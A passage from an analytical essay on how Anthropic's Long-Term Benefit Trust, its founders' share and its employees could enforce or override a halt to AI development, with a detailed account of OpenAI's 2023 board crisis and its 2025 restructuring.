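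Removing the director could take a day, but the vote would then be tied three to three, and the motion would still fail until a successor joined the board. One of the four seats is also "designated". For that seat, the board's nominating committee, which includes Daniela Amodei, can refer the Trust's choice of director, or a removal without cause, to a vote of employees.

Finding the successor is likely to take longest. A candidate has to be fit to oversee one of the world's most valuable companies, free of conflicts of interest, and willing to join the board during a fight with the company's founders. The Trust can fill seats fairly quickly in calmer times. Liddell joined in February 2026, according to *Anthropic adds former Microsoft, GM executive Chris Liddell to board* (2026), and Narasimhan two months later. But Kreps's seat stayed empty for at least five months, even though the vacancy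 had ended the Trust's majority and a stock market listing was approaching. At that pace, the model in the example would have been on sale for more than four months before the new director could vote.

The trustees could cut the delay to days by keeping a candidate in reserve who had already agreed to serve and passed the usual checks. The threat of removal might not be enough to change a director's vote, because the Trust has tended to choose people who are already rich or eminent. Hastings is a billionaire and Narasimhan runs a large company, so neither needs the seat.

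The effect of a delay in replacing a director depends on what the trustees want to stop. A new majority would arrive too late to delay a launch planned for the same month. It could still withdraw the model if Anthropic had kept all the copies, but by then customers would have built products on it and attackers would have had months to use it. The Trust would have more time to stop a training run that lasts several months. A decision to stop frontier development altogether would probably follow months of argument, so the search for one new director need not delay it much.

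### Giving the order, and dismissing a chief executive who refuses

Once four directors agree, the board can instruct the chief executive within a day. An order to postpone the launch would still leave staff free to use the model internally, perhaps to build its successor, so directors who want to prevent that have to say so. They also need to decide what evidence would be enough to end the halt, and find someone outside the launch team who can check that the company is complying. Most of what directors know about a company comes from its managers, so a chief executive who disliked the order could obey only its literal wording for weeks before the board noticed.

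If Dario Amodei openly refuses, the same four directors can dismiss him as chief executive, though that would take another meeting and perhaps another day. But the Trust cannot remove him from the board, because he holds one of the three seats that the founders' share decides. He would still vote on every later motion, including any to lift the halt, and the four would lose their majority if one of them changed sides.

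With a Trust seat vacant, a motion to dismiss Amodei would probably fail, with three directors voting for it and three against. The old charter would probably have stopped him from breaking the tie, because a vote on his own job looks like a conflict of interest, but a tied motion fails anyway. If he stayed away and the other five directors attended, the motion would pass by three to two. But Delaware law does not automatically bar directors from voting on matters that affect them, and if he attended and abstained, the motion would still fail because three votes are not a majority of the six directors present.

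The board would also need a new chief executive. The other co-founders are among those who know the company best, but they share control of the Class F share with the current chief executive and might refuse the job. An outsider would need time to learn the work, and the directors could hardly have begun looking for one without alerting him. At OpenAI, a revolt by employees and pressure from investors brought Sam Altman back four days after his dismissal. The four Anthropic directors who backed the halt would have to stay united under similar pressure, with the three who opposed it still on the board.

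## Who can override Anthropic's trust

Four directors acting together could order a halt and dismiss a chief executive who refused, but only while nobody could replace them or the trustees who chose them. Three procedures might weaken their position: a vote by a very large majority of stockholders, the founders' Class F share, and an employee vote on one of the Trust's four board seats.

### The stockholder supermajority

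When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it called the arrangement an experiment. It expected most changes to be made by agreement between the trustees and either the board or the stockholders, but it included "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority was to rise as the Trust gained seats, because by then Anthropic would have more experience with the arrangement and the decisions would matter more.

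The first figures came from the company's charter, which a LessWrong author obtained from the State of Delaware in 2024. According to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, stockholders could approve an amendment affecting the Trust in either of two ways, and both became harder a year after the Trust's powers had fully phased in:

| Route | At first | A year after full phase-in |
| --- | --- | --- |
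| One combined vote | 75% of the voting power | 85% of the voting power |
| Three separate votes | A majority of the founders' voting common stock, of the Series A preferred stock and of the other voting preferred stock | 75% of the founders' stock, 50% of the Series A and 75% of the other voting preferred |

The author expected the higher figures to apply from November 2025. Neither route counted the Trust's own share.

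For an amendment of this kind, the stockholders also needed the approval of 75% of the directors, which means six on a seven-seat board. The three directors not chosen by the Trust would have needed support from three of the four it did choose, so the Trust was well protected against changes to the charter.

The charter gives the Class T share its powers, but a separate trust agreement governs the trustees who use them. Suppose investors want to end a halt and cannot change the charter. If they could rewrite the trust agreement, they might dismiss the trustees or require them to elect directors the investors had picked. The investors would then decide who filled the four of seven board seats that the Class T share elects.

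loops concluded that the failsafe must be in the trust agreement, because the charter as amended in September 2026 gave other stockholders no way to override the Trust. Even converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the Trust's consent, as well as a supermajority of several other classes.

### A secret agreement, and what the listing changed

Outsiders could not check any of this because Anthropic kept the trust agreement private. The LessWrong author asked the company to publish it, or at least to let an independent person read it and say whether it raised big concerns. As late as May 2026, *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026), a Harvard law paper, still described the required supermajority only as "unspecified". Loops was also concerned about a second private document, the Voting Agreement. The charter implied that the Trust was a party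 to this agreement, which might therefore have restricted which directors the Trust could appoint.

The trust agreement lets the company and some large stockholders "enforce" the Trust, but this is less of a worry than it first seemed. The LessWrong author initially saw it as an easy way to subvert the Trust, but someone independent later told the author that this power is normal in Delaware and matters only if the trustees break the rules. An opponent of a halt could still try to use it. The trustees must make sure that Anthropic balances stockholders' interests against the public's, so the opponent could sue them for ignoring the stockholders.

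The listing made some of the terms public and changed others. Sharma's account of the filing lists the holder of the Class F share among those who can enforce the trust agreement. That share did not exist before the listing, so Anthropic has evidently revised the agreement since 2023. The old charter's three separate votes must also have changed, because two of them were votes of preferred stock, and the Class F and Class A shares now hold all the votes on general matters.

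Anthropic attached 33 exhibits to its October filing, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). It remains unclear whether the full trust agreement is now public and what majority of stockholders it requires to override the trust. The old charter required 85%, which suggests how hard Anthropic meant an override to be, but the current figure may differ.

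### How the threat of removal could weaken a halt

Fried and Reiter call the failsafe a "kill switch" and think it makes Anthropic a safer investment than OpenAI, whose investors have nothing like it. Their main cautionary example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it accepted a board of independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 these directors announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Counterboycotts and lawsuits followed, several American states sold their Unilever investments, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value.

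Unilever could not easily remove Ben & Jerry's directors, so it bypassed them. In 2022 it gave an Israeli company everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently, against the directors' wishes. Anthropic's managers might try to bypass a halt in a similar way, such as by transferring a model to another company. The Trust would get advance notice of some such moves, but Fried and Reiter put the notice period for certain major transactions at five days. The trustees would have to persuade four directors to block the deal within that time.

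Fried told Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, that if investors really disliked the trustees' plans, he would expect the trustees to back off, because "they don't want to be thrown out". If he is right, the failsafe could weaken a halt without anyone calling a vote. Trustees who think a model needs six more months of work might ask for only one month. Fried acknowledges that nobody has yet tested the arrangement under pressure.

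Fried and Reiter doubt that investors would remove the trustees if humanity were actually at risk, partly because investors would fear public criticism or government intervention. But investors may disagree with the trustees about the risk, or may agree and still prefer to launch. In the earlier example of a model with a 1% chance of causing a disaster, an immediate launch left stockholders better off on average. Investors who accepted that estimate would have a financial reason to remove the trustees.

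The paper appeared before the terms of the founders' share became public. Each of the seven co-founders then seemed to own a little under 2% of the company. If their votes matched their stakes, together they had almost the 15% needed to block an 85% vote. The stock market listing gave the founders a majority of the general vote, though Fried and Reiter had expected a listing to dilute them and make it harder for them to protect the Trust.

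### The founders' 50.1%

Anthropic justifies this majority by describing its co-founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a reposted Reuters report. The Class F share carries no right to profits, and its voting power stays at 50.1% however much new stock Anthropic issues. Lichtenberg writes that each founder could give away 98% of their own shares and keep the same say over the Class F share.

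The founders' share of the vote is higher than this, because together they also own about 1.7 billion Class A shares. Rijo reports that Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities. But the founders have no vote on the Trust's four directors, and they could not easily outnumber those directors by adding seats. Under the charter that Fried and Reiter examined, the board could grow without the Trust's consent only if the Trust elected at least half of the new directors. Adding two seats would therefore have left the Trust with at least five of nine.

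If no majority of the founders agrees on how to vote the Class F share, its votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so the Class A stockholders decide the outcome. Suppose three founders support a proposal, three oppose it and one is undecided, while 80% of the Class A votes are in favour. Then 80% of the Class F votes also count in favour, and the proposal receives 80% of the total.

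As long as most of the founders agree, public investors could not abolish the Trust alone in any vote that counts the Class F share. If every Class A share voted for abolition, including the founders' own, the total would be 49.9%, which is less than a simple majority and 35.1 points short of 85%. The founders would also need help, but much less. They have 50.1% and would need another 34.9 points, or about 70% of the Class A votes, to reach 85%.

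Whether public investors can reach the required majority without the founders depends on the trust agreement. They still could if the agreement leaves the Class F share out of the count, as the old charter left out the Trust's share. Amending the charter would be harder for them, because the board has to propose any amendment and Delaware law generally gives a class of stock its own vote on changes that would harm its special rights. The Trust holds the only Class T share, so it could vote down such a change.

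Gioino warned in a June headline that Wall Street could veto Anthropic's safety mission. If the Class F share counts in a vote to do that, Wall Street now needs the founders' support.

### The employees' say over one director

Employees can affect the Trust's majority through the one "designated" seat, if the board's nominating committee sends them the Trust's choice of director or a removal without cause. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter's account of the final prospectus, likewise describes one Trust seat as requiring additional approval.

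In company law, "cause" generally means serious misconduct, such as fraud, so voting against a halt would not normally qualify. The Trust can replace three of its directors for siding with management, but it may therefore need the employees' approval to replace the fourth.

Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, normally expects independent directors to do the work of a nominating committee. Anthropic put Daniela Amodei on its committee by relying on an exemption for a "controlled company", a status that KSL attributes to the Trust's power over the board. The Trust's board majority therefore helps a founder sit on the committee that can challenge the Trust. The committee acts by majority, so she could not normally send a choice to the employees by herself, and the other members could stop her if most of them were Trust directors.

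The employees presumably vote through their Class E stock, which Anthropic created for staff other than the co-founders. Class E carries no right to profits, and its holders vote only on limited matters. Zinner's description suggests that the employees can only approve or reject the Trust's candidate, in which case they would be unable to install their own. The founders cannot fill the seat either.

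The Trust therefore securely fills three seats, the founders fill three, and the seventh depends on the Trust and possibly the employees. Suppose the three other Trust directors want a halt and the three founder-elected directors oppose it:

| Designated director | Motion to order a halt | Motion to lift an existing halt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supports the halt | Passes 4–3 | Fails 3–4 |
| Seat empty | Fails 3–3 | Fails 3–3 |
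| Opposes the halt | Fails 3–4 | Passes 4–3 |

An empty seat preserves whatever the company is already doing. If the employees reject the Trust's candidate before a launch, the launch goes ahead. If the designated director resigns after the board has ordered a halt, the halt continues, because its opponents have only three of the six votes. But if the chief executive can still break ties, as the charter allowed before the listing, he could break a 3–3 tie and lift the halt.

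The employees would have the most influence if the designated director changed sides. Suppose the director supports a halt in March but votes to end it in April. The Trust removes the director, the committee sends the removal to the employees, and they vote to keep the director. The founder-elected directors now have the fourth vote they need to end the halt.

This would fit Mowshowitz's reading that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. But Mowshowitz may have meant a broader power, under which holders of the Class F and Class E shares could jointly change the Trust itself. That power would be much stronger, because they could use it to remove the trustees as well as to protect one director.

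Employees might well side with the founders in a dispute over a costly halt. Many would lose money if the share price fell, and according to a *Harvard Law Review* note that Fried and Reiter cite, employees paid in stock are likely to care more about profit than about a social mission. At OpenAI in 2023, nearly all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave after the board dismissed Sam Altman. But Anthropic's employees might support the Trust if the colleagues who had tested the model told them it was dangerous. They would also be voting on a director rather than on the halt, and some might think the Trust should be free to choose its own directors.

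The designated seat could matter even without a dispute over a halt. If it is the seat Kreps left, the Trust may need the employees' approval to regain its board majority. If Kreps left one of the other three, the Trust can fill it alone.

### Whether the founders protect a halt or control it

If Anthropic's board stopped a training run for six months and the share price fell by 40%, a hedge fund could not win a board seat against the founders' wishes. At an ordinary company, the fund could buy shares, campaign against the directors and try to replace them at the next annual meeting. Even a rival that bought every Class A share of Anthropic would have only 49.9% of the general vote. In the filing, Anthropic warns Class A investors that they generally cannot affect the outcome of stockholder votes.

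If the founders support a halt, they can protect it from almost any pressure that investors could apply through their votes. This is an advantage over an ordinary listed company, where a chief executive who believes in a halt may lose the job for it. The protection does not depend on the Trust and would cover a halt that Dario Amodei ordered himself.

A halt does not strictly need the founders' consent, provided that all four Trust seats are filled and all four directors keep supporting it. The founders cannot cancel it alone because they hold three board seats, one short of a majority, and cannot remove the Trust's directors. The Trust's majority can also refuse to propose a merger with a buyer who would end the halt.

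The founders would have two ways to end the halt. They could win over one of the Trust's directors, and the employees might then keep that director in place if he or she was the designated one. Or they could join the investors in changing the Trust. If the old 85% figure still applies and the Class F share counts toward it, that would take about 70% of the Class A votes. Those votes would be hard to get in normal times, but perhaps not if the share price had fallen 40% and the founders were telling investors that the halt was a mistake.

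A stockholder vote to override the trust takes time. A listed company has to send its stockholders formal documents and give them notice, which usually takes weeks. A two-week delay to a launch would probably be over before anyone could count the votes. A six-month pause in training would leave time for a vote, and a decision to stop frontier development altogether would give the founders and investors as long as they needed to organise one. The longest halts are therefore the most vulnerable to an override, and they would also cost investors the most.

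Much depends on what the founders want. They have a financial reason to oppose a halt, though a weaker one than their shareholdings suggest, because they have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Each would still keep about $4 billion of stock at the offering price. They may care more about keeping up with rivals they consider less careful. A founder could sincerely believe that a long halt at Anthropic alone would make the world less safe, and use the Class F share to end the halt.

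### When the founders leave

The Class F share disappears if fewer than three of the seven co-founders remain in the Founder LLC for 90 days, so five would have to leave first. With only three left, the share would still carry 50.1% of the vote. If a majority of the remaining founders can decide how to use it, two people, possibly Dario and Daniela Amodei, could then control three board seats.

Once the share is gone, Class A stockholders will decide the general vote and elect the three directors whom the founders now choose, but they will not be able to replace all three at once. KSL describes a plan to divide the board into three groups of similar size, with each director serving a three-year term. Companies have often used such staggered boards against hostile takeovers, because a buyer has to win elections in more than one year to gain control. At Anthropic, even if investors won these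 elections for several years, they would elect only three of the seven directors.

The staggered terms could also make it harder for the Trust to replace its own directors. When a Delaware company has a staggered board, stockholders can remove directors only for cause, unless the charter provides otherwise. Without such an exception, a Trust that wanted to replace a director for refusing to support a halt might have to wait up to three years for that director's term to end.

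After the founders leave, investors would no longer need their permission to use the supermajority override, but would also lose their block of votes. The old charter required 85% of all outstanding voting power, so not voting had the same effect as voting no. If the trust agreement uses the same rule and the holders of a fifth of the shares do not vote, the override fails even if everyone else supports it. Small investors often ignore company votes, so the Trust could be safer from stockholders once the founders are gone than while they are there and opposed to it.

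Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the Class T share disappears or passes to someone not bound by its mission. KSL reports that the directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions, which permit a halt but do not require one.

Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but thinks it looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. The founders' departure would remove the largest group of votes that could oppose the Trust, along with people who have worked on AI safety for years.

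## What happened when OpenAI's nonprofit board used its power in 2023

In November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Within five days they had agreed to take him back, and most of them had agreed to leave. This happened even though they had more formal power than Anthropic's Trust has today. The Trust has not yet had an open fight with Anthropic's management. OpenAI's directors did not order even a partial halt, but a board that wants a costly halt may have to dismiss a chief executive who refuses it, and this is the clearest case of a leading AI company's board trying to enforce a dismissal.

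### Full control on paper

From 2019 until the restructuring of October 2025, OpenAI's nonprofit controlled a "capped-profit" subsidiary that took outside investment. Investors could earn up to a fixed multiple of their money, and any profit beyond that would go to the nonprofit. The operating agreement put the mission ahead of profit. A term sheet also urged investors to treat their money as if it were a donation, according to Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony* (2026). After such warnings, an investor who lost money because the board had stopped a training run would have had little reason to complain.

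The caps were high, however, so Microsoft, OpenAI's largest partner, still had a great deal to lose from a long halt. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) quotes a court filing by Elon Musk's lawyers on Microsoft's terms. Microsoft could earn up to 20 times its first $1 billion. For the $10 billion it agreed to invest in 2023, the limit was $60 billion, rising by 20% a year. Until outside investors had received their full returns, Microsoft would get 49% of the profits and the nonprofit 2%.

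Microsoft had no seat on the nonprofit's board, which OpenAI (2023) described as the governing body for all the company's activities. The board had six members in early November 2023. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, the president Greg Brockman, who chaired the board, and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three, who were independent and held no equity in the company, were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer website Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

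A majority of these six could order a partial or complete halt and dismiss a chief executive who ignored the order. Because they were directors of a nonprofit, no stockholders could replace them. They could also have justified a halt that let a competitor overtake the company. Frazier quotes Brockman as saying in 2019 that OpenAI's goal was to make sure artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that surpasses humans, "goes well for the world", not to be the one to build it.

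On paper, OpenAI's nonprofit board had a stronger power to halt the company than any body at another leading AI company. But the structure left open whether OpenAI could survive the consequences if the board used that power.

### Why the directors lost trust in Altman

The directors have since explained their actions mostly in sworn testimony in the lawsuit *Musk v. Altman*. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that the jury sided with OpenAI. McCauley testified that the nonprofit's structure could resist investor pressure but needed the company's leaders to keep the board informed, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). She and her colleagues came to doubt whether they could believe what Altman told them.

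In deposition excerpts that Heath published, McCauley confirmed six incidents that contributed to the dismissal. Altman had stalled on adding an AI safety expert to the board. He had claimed that an internal safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. He had not told the directors about a test of GPT-4 in India done without a safety review, or about the release of ChatGPT. He had said that the legal department thought a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need a review. By her account, he had also misrepresented her as saying that Toner should leave the board.

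Toner testified that she learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter. She was not surprised, because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things" (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, supported the complaint about GPT-4 Turbo. Asked whether Altman had told her the truth about the lawyers' view, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Altman denied being dishonest, testifying that he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

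Several of these complaints concern safety reviews, but none is a claim that a particular model was too dangerous to release. They are relevant to the board's ability to halt the company because directors cannot stop a launch they don't know about. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers hired as an expert, testified on the assumption that Altman had skipped the review of GPT-4 Turbo and lied about it. Schizer said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.

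The board was also divided over its own membership. By Toner's account, the directors had considered several AI safety researchers, including Paul Christiano, while Altman generally proposed people with a background in commercial start-ups, and the board deadlocked. In April 2023 Altman suggested that D'Angelo step down over a conflict of interest, and Brockman agreed but gave a different reason. Toner thought they were looking for an excuse to remove D'Angelo because he had begun to supervise the company more actively. The board was so small that losing one independent director could have left the others unable to act.

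Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he explains that this was not feasible until a series of departures left a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". The three independent directors asked him for evidence, and he wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He sent it only to them, in a disappearing email, because he believed Altman would otherwise find a way to end their discussions.

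If Altman and Brockman were certain to vote no, the other four board members all had to agree. They did, but nobody had checked the evidence very thoroughly. Most of the memo's screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever testified that he had not spoken to several of the people the memo named, and that he still did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety review. He said the experience taught him the importance of firsthand knowledge.

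### The five days

On Friday 17 November the board announced that Altman was leaving his job and his board seat. Its one-sentence explanation was that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors, which hindered their ability to do their work, and it gave no example. The directors made Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chair. They expected him to stay as president, but he resigned that day. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) relayed a report of three more departures, including that of Jakub Pachocki, a director of research. According to Brockman, Murati was the only manager who had known of the dismissal in advance.

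McCauley testified that the directors soon heard reports that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Altman testified that the directors asked him to return "the next morning", a Saturday, and Fan and Nguyen cite press reports from that day that investors and employees were pressing for his return.

Over the weekend, the board also held a call with Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, about a merger in which Anthropic would take over the leadership of OpenAI. Sutskever, who opposed the idea, recalled that Toner was the most supportive director and that the others were at least not against it. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended soon after they began.

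By Saturday, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had lawyers drawing up the paperwork for a new company for OpenAI staff who left, according to California Insider's *Microsoft CEO testifies in Oakland trial, defends partnership with OpenAI*. Nadella testified that he wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from starting their own company or joining Google or Musk's xAI, Courthouse News reported. He also had to reassure Microsoft's customers that their services would continue.

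On Sunday 19 November the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the video-streaming service Twitch. Shear was the second successor to Altman that the board had appointed in three days. According to Fortune (2023), Murati, who unlike Shear knew the company, had moved to rehire Altman while she was interim chief executive.

Microsoft announced on Monday 20 November that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group there. The same day, by Fan and Nguyen's count, nearly 670 of OpenAI's roughly 700 employees signed a letter to the board. The employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated the two men and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. They also wanted two new lead independent directors, and proposed Bret Taylor, a former chair of Twitter, and Will Hurd, a former congressman who had once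 sat on OpenAI's board.

Over the next few days, the number of signers rose to more than 750, out of a staff of roughly 770, according to The Verge (2026). Murati's name came first on the letter, although she had supplied much of the evidence against Altman. Sutskever also signed, three days after voting to dismiss him. The signers told the directors that their conduct had shown they "did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI", and they rejected the argument that the company was moving too fast to be safe.

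The staff had a lot of money at stake. Before the dismissal, OpenAI had been arranging for employees to sell some of their shares to investors led by Thrive Capital at a company valuation of about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale in doubt. Joining Microsoft might have cost the employees little, however, because Microsoft was working out how to pay them for the equity they would leave behind. Heath quotes a text message in which Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, put that cost at $25 billion, or $29 billion including Sutskever's vested shares. Divided evenly among 770 people, $25 billion would be about $32 million each, though the actual holdings were surely very uneven.

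Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return. The new board would consist of Taylor as chair, former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers, and D'Angelo, the only one of the four directors who stayed. Brockman came back as president. Neither he nor Altman received a board seat at first.

When OpenAI confirmed the arrangement eight days later, Altman told staff that the company had not lost a single employee or customer, according to messages OpenAI published. Microsoft had come close to hiring almost all of OpenAI's staff. It gained a non-voting observer on the board, where it had no representative when the crisis began.

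### What the WilmerHale review found

The new board asked Taylor and Summers to oversee an independent review, and they hired the law firm WilmerHale. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and read more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings but not the report itself.

WilmerHale found that Altman's dismissal followed a breakdown of trust between him and the directors, and did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It found that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that they had acted quickly, without warning important stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. They had expected the dismissal to ease management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise the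 company.

The finding about safety is compatible with McCauley's list, because the directors could object to being misled about safety reviews without believing that any model was unsafe. Taylor made a similar distinction when he told reporters that the cause was "simply a breakdown in trust", according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024). He added that the old board had acted in good faith.

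WilmerHale's review has critics. McCauley testified that she had doubted whether Taylor, whom Altman had earlier proposed as a director, could be impartial about Altman. Shivon Zilis, another former director and a close associate of Musk, complained that the firm had not told the public what really happened. Sutskever, however, knew of no reason to question the independence of Taylor or Summers. Without the full report, outsiders cannot check how WilmerHale weighed the individual incidents. But the review's criticisms of the process match Sutskever's later sworn testimony, so accepting them doesn't require trusting the new board.

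Along with the findings, OpenAI announced an anonymous whistleblower hotline, which gave employees a way to report a skipped safety review without going through Altman. It also tightened its conflict-of-interest policy, returned Altman to the board and added three directors with experience running large organisations. But Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI at the time, testified that the directors who joined after the crisis lacked the safety experience of those who left.

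### A dismissal rather than a halt

No court or investor overturned the board's decision. The vote to dismiss Altman took effect at once, and so did the appointments of Murati and Shear. Even after Sutskever changed sides, the other three directors could probably have upheld the decision. Altman and Brockman had lost their seats, so D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner held three of the four remaining votes, and nobody inside the nonprofit could have outvoted them if they had stayed united.

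If nearly all of OpenAI's researchers had joined Microsoft under Altman, the board would have kept control of a company with very few people in it. Microsoft had negotiated rights to all the intellectual property that OpenAI developed before or during their agreement, except AGI. With those rights, its own computers and the researchers, Microsoft could probably have continued much of the work, and the nonprofit would have had no say over it. Sutskever withdrew his support for the dismissal because he "thought that OpenAI would be destroyed".

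OpenAI's staff could leave, Microsoft was ready to hire them, and investors could take their money elsewhere. The board's opponents got what they wanted in four days, and they needed neither a vote on the board nor anything like the slow procedures for overriding Anthropic's Trust.

OpenAI's employees were choosing between a chief executive most of them wanted to keep and directors who would not explain why they had dismissed him. The board had not told anyone to delay a release, restrict internal use of a model or stop a training run, so the employees never had to choose between stopping a dangerous launch and protecting the value of their shares. We cannot tell from their choice how they would have reacted if their own colleagues had shown them that a new model could help someone build a biological weapon.

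A board could also order a halt without first dismissing the chief executive. If OpenAI's board had told Altman to hold back GPT-4 Turbo for three weeks until the safety board had reviewed it, he might have complied, if only to avoid a public argument about safety. It is hard to imagine 700 people resigning over such a short delay. The crisis is a better guide to a long halt that the chief executive openly opposes, because the board would then have to remove him or give in.

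### Whether the structure or the board was at fault

Many observers concluded that the structure had failed. For Stokel-Walker, the episode showed that the mechanisms meant to oversee AI companies "may not be as powerful as they appear". Zilis recalled Nadella saying at the time that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them", which she took to mean complete control. Nadella denies having demanded Altman's return, though McCauley testified that he seemed to want the old leadership back, according to People Matters' *Nadella defends Microsoft OpenAI partnership in Musk v Altman courtroom showdown*. On the view that the structure failed, his wishes hardly mattered, because his job offer was enough to make the staff's threat credible.

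If the structure was at fault, a board that ordered a halt would be in a worse position than the directors of 2023. Dismissing Altman threatened the value of employees' shares only indirectly, through the confusion it caused. Stopping frontier development for a year would reduce that value directly and give ambitious researchers a professional reason to leave. Because the board's order would not bind a company that hired OpenAI's staff, the board would need an agreement in advance that Microsoft would not continue the same work for the halt to last.

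Others blame the directors for handling a sound structure badly, and much of the testimony supports them. Sutskever called the process "rushed", which he blamed on the board's inexperience. He had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. Murati, who shared many of his complaints about Altman, testified that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted". Nadella could not get the directors to explain their reasons clearly and called the affair "amateur city". These witnesses had different interests in the dispute, which makes their agreement about the process more convincing.

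A better prepared board might handle a halt much better. It could show the test results to senior staff before announcing anything and let the testers answer questions. It could explain the decision to Microsoft, say what evidence would end the halt, and leave the chief executive in place unless he refused to cooperate. If he refused, it would need a successor who supported the halt and had already agreed to take the job. The directors of 2023 took almost none of the equivalent steps.

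The board had a reason for some of its secrecy, though. Sutskever thought Altman would stop the discussions if he learned of them, and the earlier attempt to remove D'Angelo made that fear plausible. If the board had consulted the staff and Microsoft, they would likely have told Altman. A board planning a halt has less need for secrecy, because the testers and many engineers will already know about the dangerous result. But it would have the same reason for secrecy as soon as it began looking for a new chief executive.

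The evidence for a halt may also be unclear. Toner testified that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry", and that there is no clear-cut way to test for safety. A well-prepared board could answer the complaint that the directors had explained nothing by publishing everything it knew, but half of the company's researchers might still read the results differently and reject its explanation.

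Altman's supporters think the directors were right to reverse their decision. The directors had removed a successful chief executive on partly secondhand evidence, and almost everyone who worked for him objected. Altman testified that he returned because he believed the company and its mission were under threat. By giving way, the directors also kept the researchers in an organisation controlled by a nonprofit instead of sending them to an ordinary public company. OpenAI's lawyers pointed out at the trial that the nonprofit's stake in the business is now worth about $200 billion.

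On this view, the staff acted as a check on a board that had made a mistake, and a board with good grounds for a halt should face less opposition from them. Employees of an AI company understand the technology better than most directors do, and some joined because they were worried about its dangers. But OpenAI's staff were also waiting to sell shares, and employees who would lose money from a halt may block a justified one as readily as a mistaken one. The near-unanimous letter shows that the staff wanted Altman back, but not how many would have accepted a large financial loss for the sake of safety.

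At a meeting after the board dismissed Altman, executives warned the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if he did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that it would be consistent. Toner had a case in principle, since a charity set up to make AI go well for humanity does not have to survive if its survival makes things worse. Directors known to accept this would also be harder to intimidate, because a threat to ruin the company would not by itself change their minds.

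Whether a board should let the company collapse depends on where its people and technology would go. If the researchers would scatter and take years to rebuild what they had, a collapse might achieve much of the purpose of a halt. In November 2023, OpenAI's researchers had an offer to move together to Microsoft and continue their work. Sutskever testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which destroying OpenAI would serve its mission, but that at the time his answer was "definitely 'No'".

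## OpenAI's safety committee and its power to stop a release

The directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 formally controlled all of OpenAI. In October 2025, OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, gave up direct control of most of the business. It kept a narrower set of powers, including one that lets a committee of its board stop the release of a model without removing the chief executive. That power might have suited the 2023 directors better than dismissing Altman.

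Under OpenAI's proposal of December 2024, the nonprofit would have run charitable projects and had no more say over the company than any other minority stockholder, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). The attorneys general of California and Delaware insisted that it keep more power before they would let the restructuring go ahead. Their terms are in the restructuring agreements, which consist of a memorandum between OpenAI and California's attorney general and a matching statement by Delaware's.

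### The powers that survived

Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, only the Foundation's board can appoint the company's directors. It keeps this power as long as it holds its special Class N stock, and only it can decide to give up that stock.

The Foundation can also remove directors, but it shares that power with the other stockholders. Not For Private Gain found a clause in the company's charter that lets stockholders with two-thirds of the vote remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months. The board had nine members in September 2026, so stockholders could remove three a year. That would be hard against the Foundation's wishes. The Foundation held 26% of the common equity at the restructuring, so if votes match stakes, about 90% of the other shares would have to vote for the removal. Fundraising since then may have cut its stake to about 22%, which would lower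 the figure to 86%. Investors who won such a vote could remove directors for backing a halt, but the Foundation would choose the replacements.

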